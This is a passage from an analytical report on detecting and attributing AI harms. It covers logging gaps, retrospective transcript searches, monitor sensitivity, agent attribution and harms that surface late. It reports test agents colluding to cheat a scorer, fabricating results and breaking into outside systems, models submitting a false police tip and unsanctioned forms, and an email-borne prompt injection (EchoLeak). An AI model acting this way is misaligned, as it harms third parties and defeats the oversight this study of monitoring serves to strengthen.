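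A setting meant only for internal use caused this. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer, who attacks a model to test it.

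Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message in them. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served good or bad ends. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

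This is decent evidence about blatant requests, since a model examined all the traffic and people read every flagged transcript that had no obvious explanation. It is weaker evidence about the approach Anthropic thought an attacker might take. If someone had used a red-teaming job as cover, the transcripts would be among the 378, and staff read only 30 of those. Finding nothing in 30 is compatible with concerning content in nearly a tenth of the 378, or about 35 transcripts. The review also depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises a disguised request.

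The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026), which did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. At that time, an empty log from these platforms would have looked the same as good behaviour. Anthropic has since changed its risk assessment for that month from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made similar problems "unknown to us" more likely.

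Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable and was accessible for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

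Those two weeks fall in the period covered by Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a set of case studies from December 2025 to August 2026. They include a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, so Anthropic's monitoring does catch serious misuse. But the company chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. It also reports that only one of the misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. Anthropic evidently didn't count the contractors' use of Mythos Preview as misuse, perhaps because it found nothing malicious in it, and someone who read only the September report wouldn't know about it.

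### Models that send nothing back

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own computers, and the developer receives no conversations, classifier results or crash reports unless someone adds software to send them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that incidents involving these open-weight models are harder for developers to observe. The paper cites a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available local models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer would have no log of it.

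The developer of an open-weight model also doesn't know how much the model is used. One download might lead to no conversations or to millions, and people copy and retrain the files. If the developer runs its own chat service with the same model, its logs cover only that service. Users who want to avoid monitoring have a reason to choose the downloaded version, so the logged conversations may differ from the rest. When the developer knows of no serious harm, this mostly means that nobody has reported any to the company or the press. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy the models.

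### The case against reading more

Storing and reading more conversations would put users' privacy at greater risk. People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and thoughts of suicide, and somebody could steal a stored transcript, obtain it through a court or read it out of curiosity. Businesses also have duties to third parties, such as patients and clients who never agreed to let an AI company read their files. Anthropic's customers told it that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. If users expect a stranger to read their conversations, some will leave out details that a reviewer would need or switch to a model that nobody monitors.

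However, storing text and having people read it are separate steps, and a developer can limit each one. Anthropic's access logs make improper reading easier to detect. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that encryption and remote attestation, a way of proving which software a distant computer is running, can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also acknowledges unsolved problems, including how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates.

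Having trained reviewers read a small sample of conversations could also measure the rate of common failures, such as bad medical advice, while intruding on very few people. If 3,000 users chosen at random each shared one conversation and the reviewers found no harm, the rate of harm that they can recognise would be below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. However, users who refuse may differ from those who agree, and the sample would be far too small to measure a one-in-a-million harm.

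For rarer harms, letting customers keep the logs seems a reasonable compromise if they also have to report the incidents they confirm. Otherwise the developer receives alerts it can't check, and most of them may be false. Patient privacy is a good reason for an AI company not to read a hospital's records, but the company shouldn't count the hospital's conversations as evidence of safety when nobody has told it what happened in them.

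### Questions to put to a developer

After Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and types of evaluation its review had covered. It also asked whether the company could affirm that it had found every such incident. Questions about ordinary use can be just as specific:

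1. What share of the conversations behind the claim did you store, for how long, and what share fell under zero data retention or ran on another company's platform?
2. Which harms do your classifiers detect? Do they cover wrong answers to honest users, or only misuse?
3. On what examples did you measure how many harmful conversations each classifier misses, and when did you last plant test cases in live traffic?
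4. How many conversations did the classifiers flag, how many of those did a person read, and how did you choose them?
5. Did anyone read a random sample of unflagged conversations?
6. Which traffic bypasses the filters or the logs, including traffic from staff, contractors and testing partners, and how do you know that the list is complete?
7. If customers hold the logs, must they tell you when they confirm an incident, and how many have done so?
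8. If people can download the model, what do you know about its use outside your own service?

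## Searching old records: what developers found in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched stored records of their models' activity and found break-ins and other misconduct they had not known about. This kind of retrospective search, which looks for events nobody noticed at the time, offers a rare chance to check how well detection worked. Some of the missed incidents were found months late, so we can ask who could have noticed them sooner and what finally led someone to look.

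### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models could exploit security flaws, so it had switched off some safeguards and tried to block the agents' internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents got online anyway and copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face while looking for help with their test.

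METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then examined how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. By the company's dates, agents began leaving each other notes in May, and around May 26 an internal team noticed this and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced it to the test and saw the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server.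 OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The attack began four days later.

A Washington Post article listed in the AI Incident Database opens with the claim that OpenAI staff "didn't notice for weeks". According to the company's own chronology, people noticed three times, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. An alert that staff close as unimportant has the same effect on the incident record as no alert, so the detection probability *d* depends on people's judgement as well as on the alarms.

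Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained and disclosed it. OpenAI replied that the Reuters account contained inaccuracies but did not specify them, and its own dates match the order Reuters described.

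The outside investigators, two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher, spent only six days at OpenAI, according to their statement, reproduced by beSpacific (2026). They studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the activity in May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. They took no payment, and with some noted exceptions OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Still, the figure of 1,200 agents covers a single week, and their work can't confirm that OpenAI found everything outside it.

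Agents had also deliberately produced incorrect results in more than 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the dataset. This figure includes only the false results that somebody recognised. Greenblatt describes the examples as easy-to-notice tests. The investigators did not see any agent succeed in altering the master copies of the transcripts. The agents were mostly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and only rarely people. But a retrospective search can be no more reliable than the records it uses, and here the systems under investigation had tampered with some of them.

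### Four older break-ins

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic started searching its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Four of the six hit the same target, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April.

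In each test, the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. In one incident, the model got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it.

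Anthropic tried to notify the three victims on July 27 and could reach two, neither of which had noticed the activity. The repository's security system had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal didn't lead anyone to an AI company's test. In the terms of the reporting funnel, the system detected part of the harm, but nobody attributed it.

Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although evidence of the oldest had been in its files for about three months. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's work on monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Staff monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but they generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

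Reviewing a small random sample would probably have missed all six runs, which were about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 total. If Anthropic had reviewed 1 percent of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 6 percent. With a 10 percent sample it would have been 47 percent, and the reviewing software would still have had to identify the run correctly.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said of the two companies, "It seems like they weren't even looking." According to CTech, Anthropic later clarified that it had real-time monitoring, but nobody had configured it for this scenario because of the same kind of misunderstanding with the partner. Such gaps in monitoring limit how much any number of runs without a detected incident can prove.

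It remains unclear whether anyone saw warning signs at Anthropic, as people did at OpenAI. Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its partner had seen unusual network traffic before July 23, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. A follow-up letter repeated the question because Anthropic's first reply had not addressed it.

Anthropic's first search, in July, also missed a case. Anthropic explained in its September assessment that the search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had overlooked a set with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, and found a fourth intrusion, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

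The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose weeks of public use "without major incidents" had reassured METR. METR's remark was not false, because it was about public use and the intrusion happened in a test. But METR was assessing whether this model might take harmful actions on its own, and the developer's files contained a highly relevant example that nobody had noticed.

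Anthropic also changed how it classified the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models appeared to believe their surroundings were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and acted recklessly, and it classed both as forms of misalignment. Somebody compiling a list of misalignment incidents in August could reasonably have left out all three.

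### What the wide scan can rule out

After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first checked them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

Anthropic describes these as transcripts from its red team, non-cyber evaluations, training environments, logs of subagents "and more", so they are mainly records of testing, training and internal work. Some coverage has called them production transcripts, which could lead readers to think that somebody had searched customers' conversations with the deployed product on the same scale.

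Finding all four known cases sounds like a perfect score. To see how much it proves, let *s* be the scan's sensitivity, meaning the chance that it catches an intrusion that is in the transcripts. If the cases are independent, the chance of catching all four is *s*^4. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*s* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

The scan's sensitivity is therefore above 47 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A scan that misses half of all intrusions would still find all four about one time in 16.

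Even the lower limit of 47 percent may be too high. Anthropic knew about the four cases before it ran the scan. If the engineers adjusted the scan until it caught them, catching them hardly tests it. All four cases also occurred in cybersecurity tests from the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. If they are so alike that any scan would catch either all of them or none, they count as one trial, and the lower limit drops to 5 percent.

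What matters in the end is how many more intrusions could have escaped. If *k* others were in the transcripts and the scan missed each one independently, the chance of missing all of them would be (1 − *s*)^*k*. This stays above 5 percent for the following numbers of hidden cases:

| Sensitivity of the scan | Hidden intrusions compatible with finding no new ones |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 |
| 47 percent | up to 4 |
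| 5 percent | up to 58 |

On the middle row's assumptions, the scan results are consistent with only a handful of further intrusions in 481 million transcripts. That is a strong result, and counting transcripts without examining them could not have produced it. The bottom row is much less reassuring. The two rows differ in how well they assume the four old cases represent the ones that nobody has found.

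Anthropic could narrow the range by planting altered or invented intrusions that the scan's designers had not seen. Catching 29 out of 29 would show a sensitivity above 90 percent with the same confidence, and catching 299 out of 299 would show a sensitivity above 99 percent. The planted cases would need to vary a good deal, because a monitor can do well on most cases and still miss the most important one. When Anthropic tested one set of its new monitors on the three incidents from July, it found that they would have missed the one it considers most worrying.

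The scan was also limited because it started from signs of internet access. It could find break-ins over the internet but had little chance of finding an agent that faked its results or damaged code on an internal machine. The phrase "of similar or worse severity" also does not cover less severe cases, several of which turned up within a month.

### Smaller cases, and a very large number

On September 16, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models had concealed mistakes, invented data, looked for credentials that other people had leaked, and uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. OpenAI also set up a procedure for any employee to flag a suspected case, and promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation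 within twelve. The procedure can help only with cases that somebody inside the company has recognised.

On October 9, Anthropic published its own list of cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

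On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through a police web form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, with instructions that ruled out anything destructive but did not mention forms. It told the police that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website gave no description. The police system flagged the message as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, and that neither the company nor the police had known about it until then.

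The police called the delay "unacceptable", but it is hard to see how they could have shortened it. Only Anthropic had the record that connected the tip to a model. The message carried no name or contact details (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*), so even a detective who had read it and found it false would probably have blamed a crank.

Stan also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website, none of which the department processed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and the other 19 to August. Most were therefore filed after Anthropic had begun its first search, while it was tightening its monitoring. The police tip was also still undiscovered when Anthropic published the results of the 481-million-transcript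 scan on September 9. Either the scan did not include that transcript, or it did and nobody learned of the tip.

The table shows when each event happened and how it was discovered. For comparison, it includes a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

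| Event | When it happened | When it came to light | Who found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | Disclosed July 16; OpenAI detected activity July 19 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The victim's own response, then suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | From April 2026 | July 24 | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure |
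| Fourth intrusion by a Claude model | January 2026 | August | Anthropic | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Unsanctioned actions in UK tests | Before August 4, 2026 | Published August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | Its own testing of the model |
| OpenAI's six further cases | From October 2025 | Disclosed September 16 | OpenAI | Published with a new disclosure procedure |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | Anthropic | A look through its own test logs |
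| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | Public by October 10 | Anthropic | Reported with its review of unintended actions |

Anthropic found its four intrusions because a competitor had published a failure and an outside evaluator needed transcripts. Without those two events, the intrusions might have gone unnoticed for much longer. This is a reason to be wary when a developer reports no such incidents but has not searched for them, because it could have the same flaw in a test environment without knowing.

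The largest figure came from the news site Axios, where *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Reuters had reported in the summer that OpenAI was finding more cases in its old logs, though one source called those cases limited and believed no agent in them had left the company's own network.

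Mills relied on unnamed sources, and the total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The large total is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. In one set of adversarial experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

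So an honest speaker could report either a few serious intrusions or tens of thousands of problematic acts in the same months, because the two counts use different thresholds. Many of the acts in the larger count are near misses or less serious, and adding them to the intrusions would make no sense. But "not known to have caused real-world harm" describes only what people had found while the companies were still investigating. Mills's sources thought the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands, and Altman said OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

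### How far the findings apply to deployed systems

A defender of the safety record can reply that nearly all of this happened in testing. Developers test models for dangerous abilities without the safeguards that are on when the public uses them. Anthropic checked its ordinary protections against the three incidents from July and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, while the classifiers that stop dangerous actions by its coding agent would have blocked two. OpenAI likewise says that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

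The four intrusions that Anthropic found happened during cyberattack exercises, so they can't be used to infer a rate of break-ins among ordinary users. They still weaken the argument that a serious harm would have come to light. Anthropic noticed none of them when they happened, even though it owned the transcripts and had no customer's privacy to protect. If the four were independent, detecting none of them would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of detecting such an event, *d*, was below 53 percent. They were far from independent, so the figure is rough. *d* may also be higher for ordinary use, because Anthropic had focused its monitoring there and neglected tests. But ordinary use also includes conversations that the developer never stores, and harms much less conspicuous than a break-in.

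Another reply is that the test settings are at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that companies poorly control the places where they remove safeguards, and that the pattern is "not that frontier models are escaping". Many security experts similarly told Fried and Sabin's outlet that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. They are probably right, which is good news for preventing incidents but has no bearing on whether people noticed them. A company that neglects basic controls may well neglect its logs too.

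The damage was small, as far as anyone knows. The visa applications were unsuccessful, and a spam filter caught the police tip. Some of this was luck. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but when researchers reran the episode from various points, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The low toll is evidence about how severe these events tend to be, but the sample is small. Minor harms are also easier to overlook, so they are the most likely to be missing from the record, and an assessor would want a count of them to estimate how often a major one is likely.

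Completed searches deserve more credit than they have received. Before July, Anthropic could say only that it knew of no intrusions by its models. By September, it could report that it had searched 481 million transcripts by a stated method, found four intrusions and looked for more of the same kind. The later statement reflects less well on Anthropic but is much better evidence, because an assessor can challenge the search's assumptions, estimate its sensitivity and ask for a rerun with planted cases. Anthropic also gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, so METR can look for what Anthropic's own search missed.

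Searching old records works only where the records survive. In August, Anthropic could find an intrusion from January because it had kept the transcripts of its tests. If the same event had happened in a customer's account under a 30-day deletion rule, any unflagged text would have been deleted by early March.

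## Following outputs to their effects in the world

Even a complete transcript records only a model's inputs and its outputs, which may be text or commands to other software. It doesn't record outcomes, meaning what happens afterwards to a person, a computer system or a bank account. Most outcomes happen where the developer keeps no records. In the invented case of the man on warfarin, the transcript would be the same whether he took the ibuprofen or read the warning on the packet and put it back on the shelf. A reviewer could see that the answer was dangerous but couldn't tell whether the man bled.

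Harm can also follow from an output that looks fine. A parent might ask for the usual dose of a painkiller without mentioning that it is for a toddler, and get the correct adult dose. A developer that read every transcript without error could count the dangerous answers but not the injuries, and it would have no reason to suspect this answer.

The problem is worse when the model acts through other software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the commands with which a model operates other programs, from the company's API. Anthropic had to examine each call separately because it could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same task. Some calls ordered financial trades, but Anthropic could not determine whether the trades went through. Others appeared to steal data, though Anthropic suspected that many of these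 were security tests.

Claude classified 80 percent of the calls as coming from agents with some kind of safeguard and only 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That 0.8 percent is about 8,000 calls, and nobody could tell how many of them went wrong because the data end at the call.

### Who sees what

Up to five parties may stand between a model and its effects, though one company often fills several of the roles. With Claude Code, its own coding product, Anthropic is both developer and application builder, and it can follow a session from start to finish. With an agent that a customer built on the API, the typical division looks like this:

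| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text of each model call and the account behind it | Whether anyone acted on the output, and what happened then |
| Application builder | Its own instructions to the model, the tools the agent uses and the errors they return | What users do after they leave the application |
| Deploying organisation, such as a clinic or a shop | Its patients, customers, transactions and complaints | The developer's logs, and staff's use of AI on personal accounts |
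| User | The answer and some of its consequences | Whether the answer was wrong, and whether others got the same one |
| Affected outsider | The damage | Which model was involved, whose account it ran on, or that it was AI at all |

Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. The party that sees the harm most clearly is often the least likely to know that a model was involved.

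### Advice that a patient follows at home

When the man asks about ibuprofen, the developer's log records his question, the wrong answer and the time. He then buys the tablets at a supermarket, where nobody knows he takes warfarin. If he had gone to the pharmacy that dispenses his warfarin, the pharmacist might have stopped him.

The next person well placed to notice is the hospital doctor who treats the bleed, but only if the doctor asks where the patient got the idea. Recording the chatbot's name and the date in the notes would then connect the bleed to a product. To connect it to a particular answer, someone would need the conversation or an identifier for it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID that lets the company find the logs. In practice, the patient's phone is probably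 the best link between the hospital notes and those logs.

Even that link doesn't prove that the answer caused the bleed, since some people on warfarin bleed without taking ibuprofen. Suppose the developer finds that 1,000 users on warfarin got the same wrong answer. Of these, 300 took ibuprofen and six of them bled, but three would have bled anyway. The answer then caused about three bleeds, but nobody can say which three. To make even this estimate, the developer would need to know what the 1,000 users did and how often similar people bleed without the bad advice. Doctors could not provide this information by grading the chatbot's answers.

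### A flaw that an attacker finds later

In March, a programmer asks a coding assistant to write a login page. The code works but leaves out a check, and the tests miss this because they only confirm that legitimate users can get in. The company releases the program in April. In September, an attacker gets in through the gap and copies the customer records.

The programmer or a reviewer could have caught the flaw in March. After the release, the people most likely to notice it are a security researcher, the attacker and perhaps the victim. By then, the assistant's developer may have deleted the conversation. But software has an advantage over medicine here because programmers keep a history of every change to the code, with its date and author. An investigator can often use that history to trace a flaw to the change that introduced it.

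Many studies of AI code examine the output but don't follow it to its effects. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes an automated scan of public files that people had attributed to AI tools. The scan detected no weakness in 87.9 percent of them and at least one in 861 files. Some of those 861 files may belong to programs that nobody runs, and the files that passed may contain flaws the scanner can't recognise.

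*Bad Vibes* (2026) describes how a Georgia Tech team works backwards from flaws in real software to find those that AI-written code contributed to. The researchers start with public security advisories, which warn users of a flaw in a program. They find the change that introduced the flaw and look for an AI tool's signature on it, such as a co-author tag. AI agents with access to the code's history then investigate whether the AI-written part contributed to the flaw. By April 2026, the team had scanned over 43,000 advisories and confirmed 74 cases, 14 of them critical.

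The method depends on traces that are often missing. In a snapshot of the team's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, only 24 percent of 46,831 advisories came with a fix. Tracing starts from the fix, so the researchers presumably could not trace the other three quarters. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, 2026) that Claude Code always leaves a signature, while the inline suggestions of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, leave no trace. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose developers rely heavily on AI-written code, had more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because the developers had removed most of the signatures.

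Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is 400 to 700. If so, the team attributes 11 to 19 percent of them to AI. The estimate extrapolates from projects like OpenClaw, which may be unusual, but it is one of the few available for the attribution stage of the reporting funnel. The full detection probability *d* for a flaw in AI-written code must be lower still, because someone must first find and publish the flaw.

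The number of confirmed cases rose from 18 in the last seven months covered in 2025 to 56 in the first three months of 2026. There was also much more AI-written code, so the increase doesn't show that such code became more dangerous. An advisory comes closer to showing harm than a scanner's warning does, because the flaw was in published software, but it doesn't show that anyone suffered a loss. Linking a loss to the flaw would require the victims' own investigations to identify which flaw the attacker used.

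In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses the code itself, rather than signatures, to classify it as written by a person or a model. They ran it on more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities, and it attributed over three quarters of the flaws to people. But the detector was right only about 72 percent of the time on a test set that was half human and half AI code. Its precision and recall imply that it misclassified about 29 percent of the human files as AI.

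If people had written all the flawed code, a detector with that error rate would still have labelled about 29 percent of it as AI-written, more than the share it actually attributed to AI. The error rate on real projects must therefore be different, and nobody knows what it is. The human-written test files dated from 2008 to 2010, and models wrote the AI files specifically for the test. So we can't tell from the result whether AI introduced almost none of the flaws or a substantial share. Zhao's team also wants to identify AI code by its style and will have to overcome the same difficulty.

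### An agent on somebody else's website

A company sets up an agent to check competitors' prices, and a mistake in its settings makes it request the same pages thousands of times a minute. A small hotel's booking site goes down for an afternoon. The hotel can see when the requests came and from which network addresses, but those may belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers. The model's developer can see the account and a long series of ordinary-looking requests for prices, but may not be able to tell that they belong together. The company that runs the agent could stop it if someone there checks the logs and notices the repeated errors.

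Finding the account responsible for an agent's behaviour is the problem of agent attribution, which Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, believe they are the first to define. They cite the Hugging Face intrusion, where nothing in the attack traffic gave the victim a standard way to identify OpenAI. Their proposed solution is to plant a marker:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive string in something the agent will read, for example the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message.
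2. It notes when the agent read the string.
3. It asks each model provider to search the inputs it logged around that time.
4. A provider that finds the string looks up the account, and can warn its owner or suspend it.

In tests with operators who were not trying to hide, the search recovered every code that reached the model's input. Some codes did not reach it because many agents strip or summarise a page before passing it to the model. Codes in visible text and filenames generally survived this step better than codes in hidden fields.

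Chocron and colleagues also tried marking conversations with a combination of properties, such as topic and tone, for cases where the exact words would be lost. When three of five properties had to match, they recovered 96.4 percent of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 percent of unmarked ones. If 100,000 other conversations were active, the search would return 1,500 false matches alongside the right one. Requiring six matches out of nine would cut the false matches to about 200 but find only 79 percent of marked conversations. Investigators could start from a list of 200, but a match alone would not justify suspending an account. The conversations were synthetic, and nobody has yet reported running the search on a provider's live logs.

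A more basic difficulty for the hotel is that the agent may have left by the time the hotel calls for help. But any long string can serve as a marker if it is unique within the period searched. If a site already printed a different number on every page it served and kept a record of them, its markers would be in place before anything went wrong. The provider would still need to have kept the text, which it won't have done under zero data retention, and if the agent runs a downloaded model, there is no provider to ask.

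### Ways to join the records

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the research nonprofit GovAI, recommends more reliable agent attribution and rules on which data developers must preserve.

The most direct remedy would be for every agent to carry an identifier that the hotel could read from the traffic. According to Rao and colleagues, such identifiers are neither standardised nor mature. They also threaten privacy even when they contain no name, because the times and details of an agent's activity can reveal whose it is. Planted markers avoid this constant disclosure, but an official could misuse them, for instance to unmask a journalist using an agent for research. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, log those requests and review each match before acting.

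Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep fuller logs of what AI systems do. Besides prompts and answers, the logs would record what each tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after each action, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's AI office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices did not explain why the assistant had followed the email's instructions. To find out, an outside investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

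Logs like these cost money to store and can contain passwords and private messages. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a limited period by default, and longer for riskier work such as purchases and financial decisions. That seems sensible, but the extra detail still stops at the tool's last response, so a log can show that an order for medicine was accepted but not whether the right medicine arrived.

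Deployers could supply the missing part if they were required to pass reports of harm from the clinic to the application builder and on to the developer. At present they have little reason to. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents, and the law may forbid sharing logs that contain personal data without consent. An incident report could leave out the patient's identity and give only the product, model version, date and type of injury. This would protect most patients' privacy, though perhaps not that of someone with a rare illness in a small town. It would also make the report harder to match with the original conversation.

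Field studies would collect outcomes directly instead of relying on reports. In *Position* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop urged governments to connect information about how people use AI with information about incidents and impacts. A developer of a consumer chatbot could start on a smaller scale. If it found 1,000 users who had received a wrong answer about warfarin, it could warn them and ask what they did next. Some would object to the company searching their medical questions, but most would surely prefer that to bleeding without knowing why.

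Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy, so the replies could exaggerate the harm. Anyone who had died could not reply, which would bias the result the other way. The workshop participants also said that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study exempt from the usual rules on human subjects, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Asking people after a month would catch most of the bleeds, but it would be far too early for a harm that takes years to appear.

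## Allowing for harms that surface late

Any clean record includes some use that is too recent for its harms to have appeared. Latency is the time between an AI interaction and its harm becoming visible. The man on warfarin bled within two weeks, so a few months is long enough for harms like his to appear. Other harms take years, so the absence of known incidents from last month's conversations is almost no evidence against them.

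Some of these harms build up over many conversations. A lonely user may talk to a chatbot a little longer each month and see friends a little less. A junior programmer who lets an assistant find every bug may learn during an outage that she can't find one herself. Someone with a delusion may get a bit more encouragement every night. No single conversation does the damage, so a filter that judges one message at a time will detect little of it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues studied 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). They point out that a chatbot can make a user emotionally dependent over several weeks even if none of its outputs breaks a rule. OpenAI calls recognising risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

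Other harms come from dormant flaws, like the one in the AI-written login page, which hurt nobody until an attacker found it six months later. Dormant flaws can also surface together. If an assistant has put the same mistake into thousands of programs, an attacker who learns of it may exploit many of them in the same week.

A harm can also happen quickly but be discovered late, like the January intrusion that Anthropic found in August. Searching the logs earlier would have shortened that delay, but it would not shorten the wait for a harm that takes two years to develop.

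### How growth hides recent harm

When use grows quickly, most of it is recent. If use triples every year, two thirds of all use so far took place in the last twelve months. Many harms from that recent use will not be on record yet, even if people report every harm on the day it becomes visible.

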